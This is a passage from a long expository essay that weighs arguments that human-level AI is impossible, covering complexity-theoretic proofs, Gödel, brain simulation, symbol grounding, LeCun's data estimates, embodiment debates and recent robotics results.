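Here $s$ is a situation, $n$ is the length of its description, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice would look human. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. If half of all behaviours would look human and the margin is $1/n^2$, then when $n$ is 100 a program has to look human only 50.01% of the time, and the engineer doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

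To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x is a string of zeros and ones and $y$ is a single 0 or 1. It comes with a promise that either some efficient program of limited size always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. Ciphers give some idea of why. The output of a good cipher looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but a short program that contains the key can predict all of it.

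The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves the engineer's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to this method, as if each $x$ were a situation and each $y$ were what a person did in it.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
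5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So no fast method solves the engineer's problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

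Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in the second step. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but this step applies it to data that may have nothing to do with people, where it could fail. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could learn French, because a person who could learn every possible code could also break every cipher.

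The appendix to the original paper requires a method that works for any kind of data. With that requirement, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every simple rule from examples. Computer scientists have known this, in outline, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would "prove" that no machine can learn to sort the photographs, which machines learned to do in 2012. The same method would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

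NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a general problem and may not apply to the case somebody wants to solve. For example, *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that finding mathematical proofs is provably hard as a problem with infinitely many instances, but it also describes proofs that programs have found. One settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. Modern encryption depends on problems being hard in practice, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. But cryptographers have to choose those problems carefully, because being hard in the worst case is not enough.

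One possible answer from van Rooij and colleagues is that their data are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but objects that it still allows data in which people talk in strings of symbols that no real person would ever produce.

A better answer starts from the paper's remark that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour might include the hard cases after all. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor a person could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

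Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their generous assumptions make the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Perfect data do make the task easier, but having to succeed whatever the data makes it harder, and they don't show that the first effect outweighs the second.

A repaired proof would also have to account for the learner's built-in biases, the assumptions that make it try some rules before others. According to a report of a talk by van Rooij (Neerlandistiek, 2024), the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every real learner makes such assumptions, as vision networks do through convolution. Guerzhoy doesn't consider this the error in the proof, but a repaired proof would need to show that no bias suits human behaviour well enough. That would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour,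 which nobody has.

The theorem also requires the engineer's program to act like a person, which general intelligence does not require. A machine that outperformed people at most paid work would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI even if it worked in ways no person would. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers isn't designed to copy people.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) considers the broader claim that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Evolution did produce it, so anyone who believes the claim must conclude either that our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or that NP-hard problems are tractable. Of the two, Guerzhoy prefers the second, but the simplest response is to reject the claim. Rejecting it doesn't refute the narrower claim about learning from records of human behaviour, since evolution had no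 such records to learn from.

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest still cited their proof as a reason to call AI systems decoys. Guerzhoy says his rebuttal appeared that year in the journal that had published the proof. He has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by another route. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the argument of their 2022 book against its critics. They call a system complex if, among other things, its parts depend on each other, it never settles into equilibrium, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. They say human intelligence comes from such a system. They argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for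 limited purposes, and that computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer can reproduce what the mind does.

They make the argument more exact with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% per round, because $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a typical player gets about as many bad tosses as good ones, and so loses about 5% per round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$. If many people each start with \$100, their average wealth after 100 rounds should be about \$13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

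Machine learning normally assumes that a system will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of situations, so a low error in training does not guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee that past experience will apply in the future, but people have no such guarantee either. The gamble is non-ergodic and still easy to model, since its whole model fits in one sentence. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The lack of ergodicity therefore can't be what makes modelling impossible, and their argument depends on their broader claim about complexity.

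Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain copes with new situations "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They are also materialists who believe the brain is only a physical system, so on their view at least one physical system responds well to new situations without anybody having a mathematical model of them. To show that a machine couldn't do the same, they would have to explain why it needs such a model when the brain doesn't. They can answer that whatever a computer runs is a model, but then "model" means little more than "program", and they still have to show that no program can respond as well as a brain does.

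### Weather and proteins

Landgrebe and Smith extend their claim to "all of inanimate nature", so the weather is a fair test of it. Nobody can model the atmosphere exactly, and small measurement errors grow, making detailed forecasts useless after roughly two weeks. Five-day forecasts are still very useful. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a deep network trained on about 40 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy, without being programmed with the equations of the atmosphere.

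Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them, without simulating how the atoms move as the chain folds. Finding the best fold is NP-hard even in very simplified versions of the problem, so here too a proof of intractability would have been a poor guide to what could be done in practice.

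These successes refute the general principle that a computer must model a system exactly to perform well, but they don't show that a computer can match human intelligence. The atmosphere obeys fixed laws and a given protein usually folds the same way each time, whereas what people say in a conversation changes what it makes sense to say next.

The two-week limit on weather forecasts also shows that complexity can set a real bound on prediction. Such a bound would be a serious obstacle if an intelligent machine had to predict what a particular person will say next month. But people can't make that prediction either, and a machine only has to respond as well as they do to be as intelligent as they are.

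### What flawed benchmarks show

Landgrebe and Smith also answer those who cite rising test scores, discussing SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, a strong sign that the models had seen those solutions in training. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes problems from private software, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this difference is partly due to the newer problems being harder.

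They are right that such scores are unreliable, but the scores can be too low as well as too high. A model will score too high if it has seen the answers, and too low if the test rejects correct solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests are no evidence that general intelligence is impossible. But they predict that machines will fail on fresh, well-protected tests, because they can't handle token sequences that were absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which they don't discuss, is evidence against this prediction. Those games are small and closed, though, so Landgrebe and Smith could narrow their prediction to the open world, where nobody has yet built a good test of it.

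### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989 argued that no program could have the abilities of a human mathematician. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose that $F$ is a set of rules for proving statements about numbers, that a program could apply the rules, and that $F$ is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. If $F$ includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement $G_F$ that is true exactly if $F$ cannot prove it. If $F$ proved $G_F$, its basic arithmetic would let it also prove that $G_F$ is false, which is a contradiction. Since $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove $G_F$, and so $G_F$ is true.

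Lucas and Penrose apply this to people. Suppose that $F$ could prove everything that a human mathematician can. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G_F$ is true, but $F$ cannot prove it, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for any $F$, so they conclude that no program can match the mathematician.

The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true. $F$ can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, the mathematician would also need to know that $F$ is consistent. Since $F$ supposedly matches everything the mathematician can prove, this amounts to knowing that human mathematical reasoning is consistent, which we don't know. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, based his life's work on axioms that seemed obviously true to him, and Bertrand Russell found a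 contradiction in them in 1902. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if our reasoning did follow such a system, we should expect to be unable to prove that it was consistent.

*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among specialists who have been wary of arguments that assume human thought is infallible. Once we drop that assumption for people, we should drop it for machines too. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but an LLM isn't consistent. It can assert $G_F$ for the same reasons a mathematician does, and it will sometimes be wrong, as mathematicians are.

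None of this proves that the mind *is* a program. Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Penrose chose the first option. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thought may be some kind of computation, but not a kind that an ordinary computer can carry out. Penrose therefore has to suppose that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. Some biologists also say that organisms are not computable, but for different reasons.

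### Simulating a brain

Many people who believe AGI is possible make the opposite assumption about physics, that a computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. They argue that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would respond to questions as the brain does. This assumption is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one can't satisfy the principle in its strict form.

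Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that running the simulation would require knowing the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings the brain responds to. This is a strong practical objection, although researchers who hope to emulate brains expect to need much less detail. It also shows that Landgrebe and Smith hold only the weaker reading, since they don't claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew all this.

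Their last reply is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a real brain can't predict an open environment either, and a simulation that responded to whatever happened as well as the brain does would be generally intelligent.

Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that complexity could prevent us from ever explaining the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. This barrier would not prevent anyone from copying a brain without understanding it, and developers already build language models whose workings they can't fully explain.

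If the argument from physics is sound, it refutes the stronger reading of the computability claim by showing that some program would think as a person does. It doesn't show that deep learning could produce that program, which might not be a layered network or something that training on text would lead to.

### What networks can represent

The universal approximation theorem concerns neural networks directly. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and choose any tolerance $\varepsilon$, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

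$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b), \qquad \text{with } |f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ in that range. $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function that must not be a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system perceives to what it does, some network can therefore imitate it.

As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. It also sets no limit on the size of the network, which might need more units than there are atoms in the universe and amount to little more than an enormous look-up table. Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions, while people respond differently as circumstances change. Including the history of events in the input, as LLMs do with their context, partly meets this objection, but only for histories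 up to some maximum length.

LLMs use a design called the transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. It therefore does only a fixed number of successive operations before producing each token, however difficult the question. This limits its ability to track, for example, a ball under one of five cups that somebody keeps swapping. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer that has to answer immediately can compute where the ball is after an arbitrarily long series of swaps. But if it outputs the ball's position after each swap, it only has to compute the effect of one swap at a time.

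*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much writing out intermediate steps helps an idealised transformer. A few steps add little, but a number of steps proportional to the input's length adds much more. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. This refutes the argument that a fixed number of layers keeps LLMs from solving problems that need long chains of reasoning. However, the result only shows that suitable weights exist, and a model may never learn to write down the right steps.

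Guerzhoy classified well-known sceptical arguments and found that surprisingly many depend on this question of learning. For example, LeCun says that language models lack world models, but large enough networks can probably represent world models, so he has to argue that language models can't learn them from text. General theorems about what networks can represent don't settle what a network will learn, because that also depends on the data. The two taxi networks could have ended up with the same weights, but only the one trained on random walks learned a good map.

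## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some critics think that text is the wrong kind of data for a network to learn from, and that general intelligence requires a body. Defenders of this embodiment claim give at least four reasons for it.

| Why a body is necessary | Defender | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Words have no meaning without senses | Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist | A system without senses whose words refer to things |
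| Common sense comes from watching and handling things | Yann LeCun | A system that learns from text how everyday objects behave |
| Competence in the physical world comes from acting in it | Rodney Brooks, a roboticist | A robot whose skills come mostly from other sources |
| Bodily activity is part of what thinking is | Hubert Dreyfus and the enactive tradition | A thinker with no body |

In the 1980s, Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors and had no internal map, because he thought the world was its own best model. Dreyfus argued that skills such as driving are know-how that nobody can write down as a list of facts. The enactive tradition, which takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, treats thinking as something an organism does in interacting with its surroundings. Melanie Mitchell's list of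 fallacies also includes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

The second and third reasons are about how a mind acquires its abilities, so they are consistent with a person thinking as well after becoming paralysed as before. The fourth reason is harder to reconcile with such cases.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how you could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. If you already speak another language, this is difficult but perhaps possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages using what they already knew. Harnad thinks it would be impossible if Chinese had to be your first language, because every definition would lead you to more symbols you didn't understand, and you would never find out what any of them stood for. He thinks a computer that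 only manipulates symbols is in the same position as this first-language learner.

His solution starts with the senses. The system forms internal copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from words alone. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) studies which words a person who already understands a starting vocabulary could learn from definitions. The starting words need grounding from outside the dictionary, but the paper allows this to be innate as well as learned, so on this account not every link between a word and the world has to come from one's own experience.

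Harnad's argument is against symbols that have no connection to the senses. It is not an argument against deep learning, since he suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the distinguishing features. A network with a camera might meet his objection.

Harnad drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and the people outside think he speaks Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argues that a robot would escape this objection. Searle could carry out a chatbot's program himself and still understand nothing, but he could not take a robot's place in the same way, because sensing and moving involve more than following rules for symbols. Harnad therefore prefers a harder version of the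 Turing test, in which a machine has to match what people can do with objects as well as what they can say.

Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He thinks it does so well partly because it borrows its grounding from the people who wrote its training text, but he denies that it understands. He says that it has neither senses nor the feeling of understanding, and that we have no idea why a robot that could do everything we do would also need the feeling. His argument therefore sets no clear limit on what a chatbot can do. If borrowed grounding is enough for correct answers about horses, a critic who expects wrong answers needs another reason.

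In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, the relation that makes an internal state about something in the world. They distinguish reference from sensorimotor grounding, which links a concept to a system's representations of sensing and moving. A camera gives a system inputs, but this alone doesn't settle what its internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model could acquire reference when people's feedback rewards the model for getting facts about the world right.

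### The octopus

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, goes through their thought experiment, which runs like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
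3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. As long as they exchange small talk, A notices nothing.
4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only make some vague, encouraging reply.
5. A bear attacks A, who has nothing but sticks and asks for help. The octopus has no useful advice to give, and its pretence fails.

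Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and got useless answers. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the chatbots have read an enormous amount about both, while the octopus had only two islanders' small talk. A person who had heard only small talk would not know how to fight off a bear either. If that is the reason, the octopus fails because it has too little text, not because text is the wrong kind of data.

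Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students who read Bender and Koller's paper also consider the natural counter-arguments. One is that an octopus this intelligent would look for the simplest explanation of years of consistent messages, which is that the messages describe a real world. It would also have clues that the story overlooks. If the word "storm" comes up more often in certain months, the octopus can connect the word with something outside the cable.

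Bender and Koller's second example avoids the shortage of data. A system learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. They expect that it couldn't report how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. But researchers have solved a similar problem in translation. A network trained on English represents words with related meanings as nearby points, and so does a network trained on French. The two sets of points have similar shapes, and a program can often line them up without a dictionary. If the words for animals are related to each other much as pictures of animals are, a program might line those up too. Bender and Koller can't know without experiments whether this would work well enough for the system to count jumping dogs.

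### How much a four-year-old sees

LeCun's version is about the amount of data. In early 2024 he estimated that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That gives

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

which he put at 50 times the training text of the biggest language models. In later talks he reduced the figure for each fibre to one byte per second, and allowed for more training text and more bytes per token.

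| | Early 2024 | Later talks |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| What a child has seen by four | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ bytes | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes |
| Training text | $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | $6$ to $9 \times 10^{13}$ bytes |
| Child's data divided by text | about 60 | between 1 and 2 |

Although the child's advantage in data had almost disappeared, LeCun concluded that text alone could not lead to human-level intelligence. He could still say that the child takes in this much data in four years, while a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text.

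A more basic objection is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By the later figures, a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes. A textbook page takes up a few thousand bytes and may summarise a century of experiments. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people's actions, such as typing or solving puzzles, carry only about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. This shows how much the comparison depends on what one counts, though it is not an estimate of what a child learns.

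LeCun answers that the repetition in visual data is useful, because a network that learns by predicting missing parts needs data whose parts are related. He is right, since such a network would learn nothing from random noise. But if structure is what matters, data sources shouldn't be compared by their number of bytes.

LeCun's argument also concerns sensing more than having a body. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that seeing alone is not always enough. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but the passengers did badly on tests of depth perception until they had been able to move about freely.

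Deep networks, however, seem able to learn a lot by watching. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from a Meta project that included LeCun, describes a network that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, and it could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. Meta reported that it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time with unfamiliar objects. The network never moved anything during training. These are simple tasks, but the result suggests that a machine can learn a good deal of LeCun's kind of common sense before it has a body.

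### Colour, blindness and the concepts of the body

If some knowledge can come only from the senses, colour should be a clear example. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models trained only on text represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples pairing colour names with numerical codes. The largest version of the model could then name colours outside the examples. It could also work out "right" in a simple grid after seeing examples of "left".

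Text conveys how colours are related, and a few examples can be enough to link all of those relations to something outside the text. This doesn't show that the model knows what red looks like, but no definition of general intelligence in use requires that.

Research on people blind from birth supports a similar conclusion. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about shape, size and texture. They disagreed most about colour, even though colour is the easiest of these for sighted people to put into words, so the blind participants had not simply memorised descriptions. They seemed to reason from the type of animal and where it lives, for example that a bat has the texture of a mammal but the shape of a bird. Kim and colleagues (2021) later found that blind people often didn't know an object's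 usual colour, but understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to share a colour and two cars are not. They applied the same reasoning to invented objects.

People can also do without a particular kind of movement. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) found that people born without arms recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as efficiently as people with arms. This counts against the theory that we understand an action by rehearsing it in our own motor system. But everyone in these studies had other senses and could move in other ways. The studies show that a person can do without sight or without arms, but they leave open whether anyone could do without a body altogether.

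The best evidence that language models do miss something comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked several models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated. Some ratings were for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Others were for how strongly people experience it through each sense, or by moving a part of the body such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were closest to people's for the qualities unrelated to the senses, less close for the senses, and least close for movement.

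The models trained on images as well as text agreed better with people on the ratings related to vision. This supports the view that text leaves gaps, but also suggests that developers can fill some of them by adding data, without building a body.

The study measured whether models rate words as people do, not whether they can reason about the things the words stand for. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate a rose with smelling and still know what a florist needs to know about roses. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that when OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4 with and without image training on law exams and other standardised tests, their scores were usually the same or very similar. Training on images may bring a model's concepts closer to people's without improving its exam scores much.

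### Minds without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers is mainly interested in whether a being that had never had any senses could think. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a related case, the floating man, whom God creates in mid-air. The man cannot see anything or feel his own limbs, but he still knows that he exists.

According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could think about itself, causes and laws, and form theories about what produces its thoughts. It could not fully understand what "red" or "painful" means, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also exchange text with people, it could think about Barack Obama or water too, because its words would be causally connected to them through the people who use those words, which is how most of us think about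 people we have never met.

Chalmers then considers theories on which a pure thinker would be impossible. In each case, he finds it plausible that *some* thinking partly consists of bodily processes, action or the use of tools, but much less plausible that *all* thinking does. Only the claim about all thinking would rule out a pure thinker. This is a good answer to the enactive tradition as long as that tradition relies on examples such as catching a ball, because no number of such examples shows that arithmetic also partly consists of bodily processes or action.

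His argument rests on what we can conceive, and he acknowledges that thinking might have a hidden nature that ties it to sensing. He also concedes that a person born without senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. Showing that a pure thinker could exist doesn't explain how one could come about, so his argument doesn't refute the view that a mind must *learn* through a body. Language models make that view harder to defend, because they have learned so much without a body. But they learned it from people who had bodies, so we don't know whether intelligence could have begun without them.

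In their *Nature* comment, which claims that AI already has human-level intelligence, Chen and colleagues argue that demanding a body from AI alone is an anthropocentric bias. They say that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that we would also call a brain in a vat intelligent. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

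Two readers objected at Daily Nous. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues' standard, doing almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can, is itself anthropocentric. If controlling one's movements is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. The answer then depends largely on how many tasks it can fail and still count as doing "almost all" of them. Will Conner argues that people who require a body do so because they think general intelligence needs feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, not because they think bodies are special. He also objects to comparing Hawking, an embodied person who acted on his own initiative, with a brain in a vat.

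Hawking had also spent two decades learning by seeing, walking and handling things before doctors diagnosed his illness when he was about 21. His case shows that an intelligent mind can survive the loss of most movement, but not that it could have developed without any movement. A brain moved into a vat in adulthood would also have learned with a body, and we don't know how the alien grew up.

### Grounding without a body

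In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept something like Conner's requirement but deny that it requires a body. They define grounding as a consistent connection between symbols and a reality outside them. They take intelligence to consist of motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and argue that an agent can have each of these in a purely digital environment. Language models already predict well. To learn about causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it can do this with files and programs. Programs have also learned Go and chess by trial and error without a physical board.

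Their example is an agent that tries to earn money on the internet. It writes and sells software, keeps notes, finds out which products bring in the most, and does more of what works. A cooperative person transfers money and completes bot checks for it, but contributes no ideas.

The example is plausible, but Ma and Narayanan assume that the agent would succeed if somebody built it well enough, which sceptics doubt. The agent can also use somebody else's body whenever it needs one. Even if each of the four abilities is possible without a body, it doesn't follow that all four are possible together at a human level. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect AI to arise *first* in embodied systems, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world is so hard to build.

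Around the same time, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) proposed the opposite hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They suggest that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that the only agents agreed to be intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities evolved from the embodied intelligence of other animals. The biologist Bing Brunton adds that a brain can receive information from the world only through its body and can change the world only by moving that body.

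This is good evidence about how animals became intelligent, but it doesn't separate the body's role from that of the other traits intelligent animals share. Fellous and colleagues suggest that embodiment could turn the "simulated" general intelligence that language models may already show into "actual" general intelligence, but they don't give a test that would distinguish the two.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different definitions of embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in physical space, while Fellous and colleagues also include simulated systems that sense and act, keep their identity over time and have a body that interacts with the physics of their world.

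| System | Ma and Narayanan | Fellous and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that works on the internet and keeps notes | Grounded but not embodied | Unclear: it gets feedback, but has no body with a physical shape |
| Simulated robot in a simulated world | Only virtually embodied | Embodied |
| Physical robot | Embodied | Embodied |

A generally intelligent simulated robot would be consistent with both papers, so the real test is whether an internet agent could become generally intelligent. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the same workshop, expects systems like the talking computer in *Star Trek* to do a great deal of useful work without goals of their own, but he thinks human-like intelligence will need continual learning and some form of embodiment. He predicts the first human-like systems by the mid-2030s and says they will not be language models.

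### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots have advanced more slowly than chatbots. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the engineer Tobi Delbruck complains that, decades after the first robots, the most capable one you can buy for your home is still a "(rather dumb) vacuum cleaner puck". But research robots can do much more, including in places they have never been.

*Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru and colleagues, 2024) tested deep networks on five simple jobs, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags, in new surroundings with new objects. The networks succeeded about 74% of the time on the first attempt, and 90% of the time when a separate AI model checked the result and had the robot retry after a failure.

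Longer jobs are harder for robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a network for controlling robots, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, though it still made mistakes. Later that year the company trained a successor partly on the robot's own attempts, with corrections from people. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and the robot folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The winner of a 2025 competition with 50 household tasks in simulated homes scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. These results measure different things and later robots may do better, but these machines can do only some housework and are far from able to run a household.

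Such robots cannot refute the embodiment claim, however capable they become, because they have bodies. But a generally intelligent robot controlled by a deep network would refute the method claim. Whether a system without a body could refute the embodiment claim depends on the definition of general intelligence. Such a system could in principle get the maximum score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but might not meet Burnell and colleagues' standard, which includes motor control.

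The robots do provide evidence that a machine can gain some competence from data it did not collect itself. In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including images and text from the web and recordings of quite different robots. Chalmers likewise reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt what a text-only model has learned to the task of controlling a body. This is awkward for Dreyfus, who thought that know-how and knowledge of facts were fundamentally different. It also counts against the strictest reading of Brooks, on which a machine must build its competence through its own actions from the start.

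Brooks now makes a narrower argument. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that developers train robots largely on video, which contains no record of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, and a person with numbed fingertips takes about four times as long to pick up a match and light it. If he is right, robots will stay clumsy until engineers give them a much better sense of touch and a way to collect data from it. That would be a reason to build better hands, but a deep network could still learn to use them.

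## Whether general intelligence needs the structure of a brain

Real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones and probably learn by different rules. Animals are born with much of their wiring in place, and a human brain uses less power than an incandescent light bulb. Giving a network better robotic hands would not remove these differences. General intelligence requires a brain's structure only if at least one such difference is essential to it. But a feature of the brain may have evolved only because food was scarce or because infants had to survive, and a machine might do without it or get the same result in another way.

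### What a single neuron does

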